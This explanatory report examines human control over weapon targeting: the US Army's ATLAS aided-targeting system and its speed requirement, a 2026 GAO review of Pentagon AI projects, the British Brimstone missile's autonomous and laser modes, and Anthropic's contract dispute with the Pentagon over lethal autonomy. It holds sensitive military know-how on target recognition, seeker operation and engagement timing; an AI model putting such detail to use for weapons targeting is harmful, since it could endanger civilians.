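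In military usage, to "engage" a target is to attack it, which includes both finding the target and firing at it. A company could read the speed goal as a request for a better sight or for a gun that picks its own targets.

Outside experts interpreted the notice differently. On 26 February the news site Quartz published the details under a headline about "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, saw the notice as a step towards them and expected the limits on full autonomy to be dropped "as soon as it's politically convenient". Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, pointed to a line about automating "parts of the fire control process" and took this to mean that a person would still decide to fire.

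Some people in the Pentagon saw the problem before any journalist did. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) reports that the notice surprised the department's own Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and that within hours the center's head was worried about a "firestorm" of bad coverage.

### What the Army added

Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) cites an Army official who said the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" the correction to the AI task force of Army Futures Command, which is in charge of modernisation. The Army also began drafting talking points. Nobody had formally refused the notice, and the evidence that prompted the change was a news story, not a design or test result.

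Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed the new three-sentence paragraph. In it, the Army says that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons "remain subject to the guidelines" in Directive 3000.09 and that Pentagon policy on autonomy has not changed. It also promises to evaluate all uses of AI in the programme for consistency with the department's legal and ethical standards.

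| | Original speed target | Added paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | At least three times faster | None |
| Baseline | The current manual process | Existing policy and standards |
| What a tester would need | A stopwatch and a trained crew | A definition of "appropriate" human judgment for this gun |
| What an engineer would change | Sensor, software, gun controls | Nothing identifiable |

The first two sentences of the paragraph restate obligations that already bound the Army. The third adds a promise of evaluation, but doesn't specify who would do it, when, or what would count as failing. The Pentagon did not adopt its ethical principles for AI until February 2020, so an engineer looking for the AI standard in March 2019 would not have found one, though lawyers could still have applied the law of war.

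The added paragraph may have had some effect on bidders, since a company that had thought of offering a gun that could fire on its own now knew that the Army was nervous about the idea. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's office for this policy, told Defense One that a wording change sounded like a good step. But he also thought it critical for any revision to clarify the degree of autonomy and the level of human involvement, and the added paragraph clarifies neither.

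Referring readers to the directive left the human role unclear, because officials described the directive differently. Ryan McCarthy, then Under Secretary of the Army, told a reporter that "our policy is having a human in the loop". A Pentagon spokesperson, asked about the same policy, advised against using that phrase, since the directive doesn't contain it.

The engineers had a much more concrete safeguard in mind. Bob Stephan, the ATLAS project officer at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal, explained in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) that a soldier has to press a palm switch before the gun can fire, because otherwise the firing pin never reaches the weapon. Engineers can build this safeguard, and testers can check it by trying to make the gun fire without the switch. If the Army had put it in the added paragraph, every bidder would have known that software must not be able to fire the gun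 by itself.

Russell objected that an army could easily remove the approval step later, for example by rigging a motor to press the switch. The same is true of almost any safeguard on a vehicle, though defeating a mechanical one requires a visible modification. A more ordinary limitation of the palm switch is that it shows only that somebody pressed it.

### How aided target recognition works

Aided target recognition is software that searches sensor images for possible targets and points them out to a person. The Army has long preferred "aided" or "assisted" to the more common "automatic". Don Reago, who directed its night-vision laboratory, explained that "automatic" plays down the human role. By late 2020 the Army had also replaced "Automated" with "Aided" in ATLAS's full name, as in the title of the Army video *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020).

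In ATLAS, an infrared camera on top of the turret turns constantly and records heat. In the first step, detection, the software looks for patches of the image that might be an object, such as a warm engine against cool ground, and keeps those that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more hidden vehicles but also raises more false alarms, such as sun-warmed rocks.

Next the software classifies each patch by comparing it with patterns it learned from labelled images. Telling a vehicle from a person is fairly easy. Telling a tank from a lorry is harder, and telling a Russian T-90 from a German Leopard 2 is harder still, especially at long range or when a wall hides part of the vehicle. The Army would have to assemble large image collections for this, protect them against planted false data and keep them up to date.

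The software can then rank what it has found. This was a planned upgrade in 2020, meant to show the operator which targets were most dangerous and needed dealing with first. The results appear as thumbnails down the left side of the touchscreen. When the operator taps one, the turret turns to point the gun at the centre of the object, and the fire-control system recommends ammunition and a setting, such as a burst or a single shot. The operator looks at the object through the gunsight and can accept the recommendation and fire, change the settings or break off.

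None of these steps establishes that the object is an enemy that may lawfully be attacked. In Reago's example, the system alerts the soldier that a person "appears to be carrying a weapon", and the soldier must judge whether that person is hostile. A correctly classified tank may still belong to a friendly unit or have a crew that is trying to surrender.

Accuracy figures for target recognition can mislead. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, aided target recognition correctly identifies images of threats up to 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the software recognises 98 per cent of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else. If the camera sees 200 objects and 4 of them are enemy vehicles, the software will list about 4 real targets (0.98 × 4) and about 4 false ones (0.02 × 196). Half the list is wrong,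 even though the software is 98 per cent accurate on both kinds of object. Russell suggested imagining the system in the car park of a truck stop, where vehicles and people move unpredictably and close together.

The operator is supposed to remove the false half by looking through the gunsight. Engineers told Breaking Defense that they had involved the crew at several points so that its role would not be limited to pressing a button at the end. The crew can switch ATLAS off, keep searching with their own eyes, add objects to the list or delete them, and decide through the sight whether to fire. The engineers called the items on the list "objects of interest", though they had to stop themselves from saying "target".

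Whether operators use these chances depends partly on small design choices. Scharre argued that bright red cross-hairs around an object would encourage people to shoot when they shouldn't, while a yellow outline, and training that holds soldiers answerable for every civilian death, would make them careful. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, also affected crews of the Patriot air defence system in 2003. It gets worse when people are in a hurry, which is relevant to ATLAS because it had a speed target.

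### Three times faster, in seconds

The Army has declined to say how long a crew takes or how much faster ATLAS made it, so the figures below are invented. If a trained crew needs 24 seconds from starting the search to firing, a crew working three times faster needs 8 seconds.

| Step | Manual crew | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Search and detect | 9 s | 2 s |
| Select the target and aim the gun | 4 s | 3 s |
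| Choose ammunition and measure range | 4 s | 0 s (while the gun turns) |
| Look through the sight and decide | 6 s | 2 s |
| Fire | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 24 s | 8 s |

The software and the turret take 5 seconds and the shot takes 1. If *T* is the manual time, *k* the required speed-up and *m* the time for everything except the operator's decision, the decision can last at most *T*/*k* − *m* seconds, which here is 24/3 − 6 = 2. If the operator still takes 6 seconds to decide, the total is 12 seconds, which is only twice as fast as the manual process, so the system fails the requirement to be three times as fast.

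Two seconds is probably enough for the operator to see a vehicle in the sight, but hardly enough to notice a marking on its side, recall that a friendly platoon was due on that road, or ask on the radio. Yet the operator still selects the target, presses the palm switch and is free to refuse, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous, nobody has broken a rule, and the system would pass a timed test.

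The words "at least" make it worse, because they give companies a reason to compete on speed. If a company promised a system four times faster, the system would have to finish in 6 seconds, which by the formula leaves the operator no time. The operator could meet that limit only by deciding while the turret was still turning, before the sight showed the object clearly.

The result also depends on what the tester times. The Army's later promotional claim, three targets in the time of one, measures a rate over several targets. In the example, the software finds all three vehicles in the first 2 seconds. Tapping, turning and firing then take 4 seconds per vehicle, which leaves 10 of the 24 seconds for three decisions, or about 3.3 seconds each. That is more than 2 seconds but only a little over half of what the manual gunner had.

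Scharre hoped for the opposite effect. He told Quartz that the system would ideally "maximize the amount of time for human response". The same equipment could have done that if the Army had kept the old 24 seconds, because the operator could have spent 18 of them examining the target. No army would choose to be that slow in a duel between tanks, where the delay can get the crew killed. But the speed goal applied to every engagement, including one with a pick-up truck that might belong to a farmer.

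With a small change of wording, the Army could have avoided most of the problem by applying the requirement to be three times faster only to aiming the gun and loading its settings. In the example, that part falls from 17 seconds to 5, which is 3.4 times faster, and the operator keeps the full 6 seconds. The specification could also have required trials with friendly and civilian vehicles among the targets, and limited how often operators under time pressure fire at the wrong ones. That would test the operator and the machine together, which timing alone can't do.

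### The 2020 trials and later requests

From August 2020 the Army brought small groups of soldiers to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to try ATLAS, mostly on a virtual-reality copy of the screen and controls. C4ISRNET reported that 40 soldiers had taken part by late October, while Breaking Defense reported 44. None of them had fired live ammunition. The Army called the sessions "soldier touch points", which are meant to gather users' opinions while changes are still cheap. Officials said formal developmental tests would come much later.

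Reporters tried the system that October. The sensor was mounted on a 50 mm cannon in an unmanned turret, and the crew station was in a separate vehicle for safety. The Breaking Defense reporter's screen showed dummies representing infantry and vehicles, and a real pick-up truck. When he tapped the infantry, the gun turned towards them and selected a burst of shells timed to explode among them, but the fire button was disabled.

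The C5ISR Center's project lead, Dawne Deaver, said soldiers would still be able to override the system and decide whether a target was a threat. But she described the benefit as letting crews attack several targets in the time they now spend on one. Both statements can be true, but the reporting from Aberdeen gives no figures for how long soldiers looked before deciding or how often they tapped the wrong object.

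The Army also hoped that AI would let one soldier do the jobs of both commander and gunner. In an Abrams, the commander chooses a target and the gunner sees it through his own sight before firing, so two people have a chance to notice a mistake, and merging the jobs would leave only one. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted the idea for a different reason, that a crew receiving large amounts of data from drones and satellites may need somebody whose whole job is to interpret it.

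A live-fire trial was due within weeks, and the Army was to decide its next step soon afterwards. No public decision to field ATLAS appears to have followed. The two centres behind it have kept looking for the same kinds of technology. In July 2025 the C5ISR Center asked companies about AI for recognising targets by radar, in the U.S. Army's *AI Based ATR (ABA) Technologies for Radar* (2025). ATR stands for "Automatic Target Recognition", the term that Reago said the Army avoided. Radar engineers usually use this term, so the choice may mean nothing, but the Army's care over wording in 2019 had evidently not become a rule. The Armaments Center has since approached industry about ground-vehicle sensors in the U.S. Army's *Fire Control Sensor Market Availability*.

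If a descendant of ATLAS is ever fitted to a vehicle, the Army will probably buy it as a component of that vehicle. Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that the office buying the vehicle usually manages the targeting aid too. The vehicle's programme then shapes the contract and the test plan, with little regard for what is specific to AI. A vehicle has hundreds of requirements, such as those for armour, fuel and weight, so a requirement to give the operator enough time to look at a target could easily be overlooked.

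### What GAO found in ten AI projects

Seven years after the ATLAS notice, GAO looked at whether Pentagon projects were applying the department's AI principles. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837) on 14 October 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review in its report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill.

The standard for the Army's notice was the department's policy on "Responsible AI", its term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. Requirements validation is the tenet that applies to a notice like this, because it says the principles should appear in what the department orders.

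GAO surveyed ten organisations and asked each about one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the organisations as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. Eisner's NPR article *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that three of the projects included weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition.

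The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It relied on officials' accounts of their own projects, and GAO warned that the answers can't be generalised. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher.

The answers on organisation were fairly good. All ten had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

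The answers about the products were weaker. Four officials reported that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this, although that is also when requirements are easiest to add. A project can also have sound safety requirements that nobody wrote with the tenets in mind.

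Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. It is unclear whether the other four projects were safer or their teams had looked less closely. Seven officials expected the system's output to be monitored continuously once it was in use, and three didn't know whether it would be. Monitoring matters a good deal for target recognition because an enemy can change its camouflage soon after the last test.

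Officials said that more access to people who know the guidelines would help. The Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place. The Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. This also makes testing harder, because a Pentagon manual cited by Courtney requires the government's test images to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers can hardly confirm this if the company won't disclose what it trained on.

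The council through which the organisations were supposed to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon's AI office blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations told GAO that a meeting could have helped with problems they had run into during those months. The office also told GAO that it was unlikely to fill its vacant Responsible AI posts during its reorganisation.

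No official can stop a project solely for ignoring the tenets. Czyz told NPR that they are in "a memo", not a formal instruction. Meanwhile, in a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Courtney, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum also creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive it.

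GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter, with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and address its staff shortage. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations that remain open. It did not recommend that programmes write the tenets into their specifications, although four of the ten had no matching requirements.

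The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. NPR asked when it would carry them out and got no reply.

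## Brimstone: how British forces added operator control to an autonomous missile

Brimstone is a British missile of about 50 kg that jets launch at ground vehicles. The Ministry of Defence ordered it in 1996 to find and attack tanks by itself after launch, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) put it into service in 2005. In 2007 the ministry paid for another way of guiding it, in which an operator marks the target with a laser. Operator control was therefore added after the missiles had been designed, tested and delivered, whereas with ATLAS the US Army tried to settle the human role in a notice to industry before it had bought anything.

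### A missile for massed tanks

In the 1980s NATO expected Soviet tanks to far outnumber its own. RAF jets attacked tanks with the BL755, an unguided cluster bomb, and had to fly within range of the surrounding air defences to drop it. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, reports that RAF analysts expected a war to end before Britain could train new crews or take delivery of new aircraft. Each crew would therefore have to survive several missions. The RAF wanted a missile that a pilot could launch from a distance before turning for home.

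Feasibility studies began in 1982, but the government withdrew the money as the Cold War ended and restored it in 1993. *Major Projects Report 2004* (2004), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the later history. The ministry invited bids in December 1994 and received five. Its assessors found that Brimstone outperformed the others "by a comfortable margin" and was the most cost-effective. GEC-Marconi won the contract in November 1996.

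The auditors list ten key requirements for the missile, and the second is "Autonomous operation after launch". The others include the types of vehicle it had to attack, the probability of a kill, resistance to countermeasures, and reliability. None concerns an operator's ability to choose a target or stop an attack after launch. The RAF wanted autonomy partly for the safety of its own crews, because a jet that can leave as soon as it fires spends less time under fire. A missile that needed a laser on the target until impact would have failed the second requirement.

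Think Defence reports that the manufacturer, by then called Alenia Marconi Systems, proposed a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, three years before the ministry finalised the production contract. The ministry did not take up the proposal and bought American Maverick missiles for its Harrier jets as a stopgap.

The original programme ran late and over budget. A minister told Parliament that the forecast cost at contract had been £783 million, with service expected from October 2001 (Hansard, 1999). By March 2002 the forecast was £809 million (Hansard, 2002). In 2004 the National Audit Office put it at £941 million, against an approved £814 million, and expected the missile to be 42 months late. Capital charges, which grew as deliveries slipped, accounted for £118 million of the increases.

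Eleven months of the delay came from a risk that the missile would fall back into the aircraft after launch. Trial flights stopped while engineers investigated, so the checks for danger to the crew evidently worked. Meanwhile, the ministry spent £19 million modifying the old cluster bombs.

### How the seeker searches

Before launch, the missile receives a target position and three distances along its path: where to start searching, where to stop, and where to destroy itself. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, describes the flight. The missile flies to the start point on autopilot, so it can pass over friendly troops without looking for targets among them. Its radar then searches until it finds a target or reaches the stop point. If it finds nothing, the missile flies on and destroys itself.

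The radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.2 mm. A short wavelength allows a small antenna to form a narrow beam. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the beam's width as 1 degree, which is about 17 metres across at a distance of 1 km. The radar covers a strip of ground across the missile's path, and the strip moves forwards with the missile, which is why Mulholland calls it a "push-broom".

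The radar measures distance by transmitting continuously while changing its frequency at a steady rate. An echo comes back at the frequency the radar was sending a moment earlier, so the gap between the echo's frequency and the current one shows how far the signal has travelled. If the frequency rises by *B* hertz in *T* seconds and the gap is *d* hertz, a stationary object is *cTd*/2*B* metres away, where *c* is the speed of light. Software compares the pattern of echoes with a library of targets. Think Defence writes that the software can distinguish a tank from a lorry, a building or a tree, and can choose the best point on the vehicle to hit.

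Crews can fire up to 12 missiles together, so the designers had to keep them from all targeting the same tank. In a column attack, each missile targets a different vehicle in the line, according to the order of release. In an area attack, the missiles search different patches of ground around the target point. In a point attack, they all search the same patch.

As with the anti-ship missile, whether Brimstone counts as autonomous under the US definition depends on the order the crew is given. It is semi-autonomous when the crew fires at a particular column of tanks, and autonomous when the crew fires into an area where armour is only likely to be present. The missile's settings could be the same in both cases.

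The search area limits where the missile can attack and, because the flight is short, when. The missile's true range is secret, but Think Defence cites 8 km as a published figure for the original version. At an assumed average of 400 metres per second, the missile would cover that distance in 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 280 metres. A car could therefore enter the search area after launch, though far less can change than during half an hour of loitering. Inside the area, civilians depend on the target library for protection. Relying on the library is reasonable against an armoured division in open country, where few civilian vehicles resemble tanks.

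For the RAF's 2005 trials, Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 missiles, while Think Defence gives 30 from 31 for firings in California that October. These figures measure how often the missile hit a target, not how often it would choose the wrong one. Even if none of the 31 missiles attacked a wrong object, the calculation used for the invented munition would let testers be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of such attacks was below about 9 per cent.

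### Why the original did not suit Iraq and Afghanistan

Brimstone entered service on 31 March 2005 on the Tornado, a two-seat strike jet. By then Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who drove pickup trucks and hid among civilians. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile had been a problem for military planners since its introduction because it used a radar seeker and crews could not guide it after launch.

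Rules of engagement are orders on when and how forces may attack. According to Defense Media Network, the rules in these wars required a person to watch each engagement until impact, which ruled out a missile that found its own target. The article explains that a school bus looks much the same on radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

This is a trade-press account, and governments seldom publish their rules of engagement. The manufacturer became part of MBDA in 2001, and MBDA's product sheet *Brimstone* (2018) indirectly supports the account by advertising operator control as a way to "meet restrictive rules of engagement". British officials were vaguer. Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, the head of the RAF, said in June 2008 that the change would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment".

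Torpy's remark suggests a more ordinary reason for the change. The insurgents had hardly any tanks, and the RAF had bought a missile whose software was designed to find them. Crews needed a small weapon that could hit a building or a pickup, but the Maverick's warhead was very large. The original Brimstone would have been of little use even without restrictive rules.

The rules probably still determined what kind of upgrade the RAF bought. Engineers could in principle have added pickups to the target library and left the missile to find them by itself, but it could not have identified who was inside, and nobody would have been guiding it at impact.

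### The urgent upgrade

The Ministry of Defence paid for Dual Mode Brimstone as an urgent operational requirement, Britain's fast route for buying or changing equipment that a current operation needs. It signed the development contract on 10 August 2007. Engineers fitted existing missiles with a new seeker that combined radar with laser guidance, and changed the software. Trials took place in autumn 2008, and a Tornado first carried the new version on an operation over Iraq on 18 December. The Tornados moved to Afghanistan in 2009.

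With laser guidance, an operator in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The operator chooses the individual vehicle and keeps watching it. If a civilian approaches the vehicle, the operator can in principle move the laser spot to empty ground, provided the missile still has room to turn. Crews can also combine the laser with the radar to hit fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings.

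| | Original missile | Laser mode added in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Massed armoured vehicles | Individual vehicles, buildings and people |
| Operator's role | Sets the search area and attack mode before launch | Marks the target until impact |
| Aircraft after launch | Can turn away at once | Must keep the target in view, unless someone else marks it |
| From contract to service | November 1996 to March 2005 | August 2007 to December 2008 |
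| Development cost | £370 million | About £10 million |

The development costs come from a minister's answer to Parliament in 2010, which Think Defence quotes. The ministry also said that converting each missile cost £35,000 to £45,000 and took six to nine months. MBDA had delivered 500 dual-mode missiles by February 2012. If all of them were conversions, the work cost between £17.5 million and £22.5 million. Adding development brings the total to roughly 3 per cent of the £941 million forecast for the original programme.

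Late safety requirements usually cost much more than this, but Brimstone had some unusual advantages. The manufacturer had worked on a laser version years before. The missile derived from the American Hellfire, which already used laser guidance, and a small laser seeker fitted into its nose without disturbing the radar. RAF jets already carried equipment for marking targets. The insurgents in these wars also had few weapons that could reach a fast jet at height, so a crew could stay and watch. Against an army with modern air defences, the crew would face the danger that had led the RAF to ask for autonomy.

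The time lost to the delay mattered more than the money. For three years and nine months, the RAF owned a new precision missile that was unsuitable for the wars it was fighting.

The pressure for operator control came, unusually, from the people who wrote the rules for a particular war, who could in effect refuse the missile. Requirements officers had demanded autonomy, and the missile had passed its trials. A legal review under Article 36 would not necessarily have stopped it, because a missile can be lawful against tanks in a desert and still be a poor choice in a town. The people who wrote the rules also belonged to the organisation that needed a usable weapon, so their refusal led to a new specification and the money to meet it. In peacetime, the same objection might have led only to written guidance.

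### The radar-only mode

The upgrade added laser guidance to Brimstone but kept the autonomous radar-only mode, which crews can still choose in the cockpit. CSIS describes a missile that can switch between laser guidance and autonomous targeting. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists three modes: laser, laser with radar, and "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement".

The RAF used the radar-only mode in combat in Libya in 2011. For the first months of that campaign, Tornado crews fired dual-mode missiles one at a time, guiding them by laser, and at one point had fewer than ten left in the theatre. On 15 September, two Tornados attacked armoured vehicles near Sebha, about 400 miles south of Tripoli, with 22 of the original radar-guided missiles. One aircraft fired 12 of them in a single salvo.

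According to the mission summary quoted by Defense Media Network, observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and thought others had probably been destroyed or badly damaged. Damage assessment was still under way, so the summary does not account for every missile. NATO had located the vehicles in advance, which would probably make the attack semi-autonomous under the US definition. But no operator assigned missiles to individual vehicles or guided them to their targets.

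The missiles fired at Sebha had none of the new laser equipment. The setting had changed since Iraq, from a few men in a pickup to a large group of armoured vehicles, and the rules that applied had presumably changed too. This seems a sensible use of both modes. It also means that the restriction on autonomous use lay in the orders for each campaign, which commanders can change much faster than engineers can change a missile.

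The dual-mode specification required the missile to accept an operator's guidance, which testers could check, but it did not require an operator to guide every shot. The ministry could have specified a lock on the radar-only mode that could be opened only with a senior officer's permission, but there is no public sign that it considered one.

Development of autonomous attacks has continued alongside the laser modes. In a maritime trial described by MBDA, one press of a button sent several radar-guided missiles against small boats. The missiles destroyed three boats inside a defined area and left neutral vessels nearby undamaged. This is the manufacturer's account of a single trial, but unlike a hit rate, it reports what happened to harmless objects in the search area.

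The RAF kept ordering the dual-mode version, which has the laser. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks* announced hundreds more to replace those used in Afghanistan and Libya. Between November 2014 and mid-September 2016, British aircraft used 230 Brimstones in Iraq and Syria at an estimated cost of £18.7 million, or about £81,000 each. Brimstone 2, which has a longer range and a better seeker, entered service in 2016 after a £170 million investment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Improved Brimstone missile enters service with RAF*.

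The next version, Brimstone 3, also keeps all the modes. DE&S, the ministry's purchasing organisation, expected it to replace every earlier variant in 2022, but it is also late. In October 2026 the ministry told Parliament that operational clearances were in place for its use on Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft. A Protector crew sits on the ground, perhaps in another country, so it needs a radio link as well as a laser to mark a target.

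Britain has also supplied Brimstone to Ukraine, whose forces have launched it from trucks. A truck crew several kilometres behind the front can't see the target to mark it with a laser, so unless a spotter or a drone marks it, the crew has to rely on the missile's radar. A buyer may therefore get a missile with operator control but be unable to use that control from a different launcher.

### JSP 936 and the wording on human involvement

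Britain's Ministry of Defence now has a general directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which applies before a weapon is deployed in war. Under it, project teams must assess ethical risks and manage them throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, version 1.1 is dated 13 November 2024 and sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight".

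The wider British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, dates from 2022. The Cove quotes its position as "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording is close to that of the forty-two states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. The term "context-appropriate" brings it nearer to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

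Under the 2022 policy, human involvement can mean either supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Brimstone's laser mode fits the first description, and the start, stop and self-destruct points of its radar mode fit the second. Both modes could therefore satisfy the policy in the right setting, so a project team that wants an operator to guide every attack has to write that into the specification.

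A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons has criticised the lack of a clearer boundary. In December 2023, before JSP 936 appeared, it urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of their life cycle. It also doubted that the ministry's purchasing system was suited to AI. The ministry replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt an official definition, partly because technology could soon make one out of date. That worry is fair, but the American directive uses a definition to decide which weapons need senior approval.

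Asgard, a British Army project that uses AI to pass targets from sensors to weapons more quickly, is a later test of the policy. The Army tried it during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. No risk assessment of Asgard under JSP 936 appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how the ministry classified the risk or who approved it.

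## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on weapons use written into a supplier's contract

The armed forces themselves set the limits on how crews used Brimstone, but a seller can also set limits. Anthropic, an American AI company, sells Claude, a family of large language models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with other programs. Its terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In 2025 the Pentagon, which the court papers call the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both prohibitions. Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the department declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted legally.

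### A usage policy as a constraint

A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. Unlike a specification, which describes what a product must be able to do, it can forbid uses the product is capable of. It matters more for a general-purpose model than for a missile, because the model is not designed for one particular weapon. An analyst can use Claude to summarise reports, and an engineer could connect the same model to a drone's camera and controls. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a set-up in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack and launches the strike.

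Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the contract in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had relaxed its policy to let these customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but it kept the two prohibitions throughout.

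The Pentagon seemed content with these terms for a long time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

A weapon in which Claude selected and attacked targets by itself would need the senior review under Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt. Anthropic's prohibition would have stopped such a project before there was a design to review. The prohibition seems to have allowed semi-autonomous uses, such as software that ranks targets for an operator to choose from.

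### The "any lawful use" policy

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to include "any lawful use" language in any contract to buy AI services. The instruction appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

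Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law of war and American statutes still bind the Pentagon, but the supplier adds no restrictions of its own. No federal statute specifically prohibits autonomous weapons. The requirement for appropriate human judgment comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the White House has since ordered it to update. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore relies on the department to follow its own rules and keep them in place. The clause also sets no maximum error rate for the model.

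### How the talks failed

From 4 December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei told him that Anthropic's product was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The under secretary also sits on the senior review before formal development, so Michael was the right official to tell, but Amodei told him in a contract negotiation rather than a weapons review.

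Amodei wrote that Anthropic had concluded from training and testing that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In an email of 15 January he attributed the limits to knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin's account of the emails contains no error rates. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

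Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its prohibitions. He regarded this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. This is probably the Pentagon's best factual point about the negotiations, because an officer who had to phone a software company during an attack would have a serious problem. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

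Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

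Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. In a social media post just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider ban.

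Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day, the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which send disputes to different courts. Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March.

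| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
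| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

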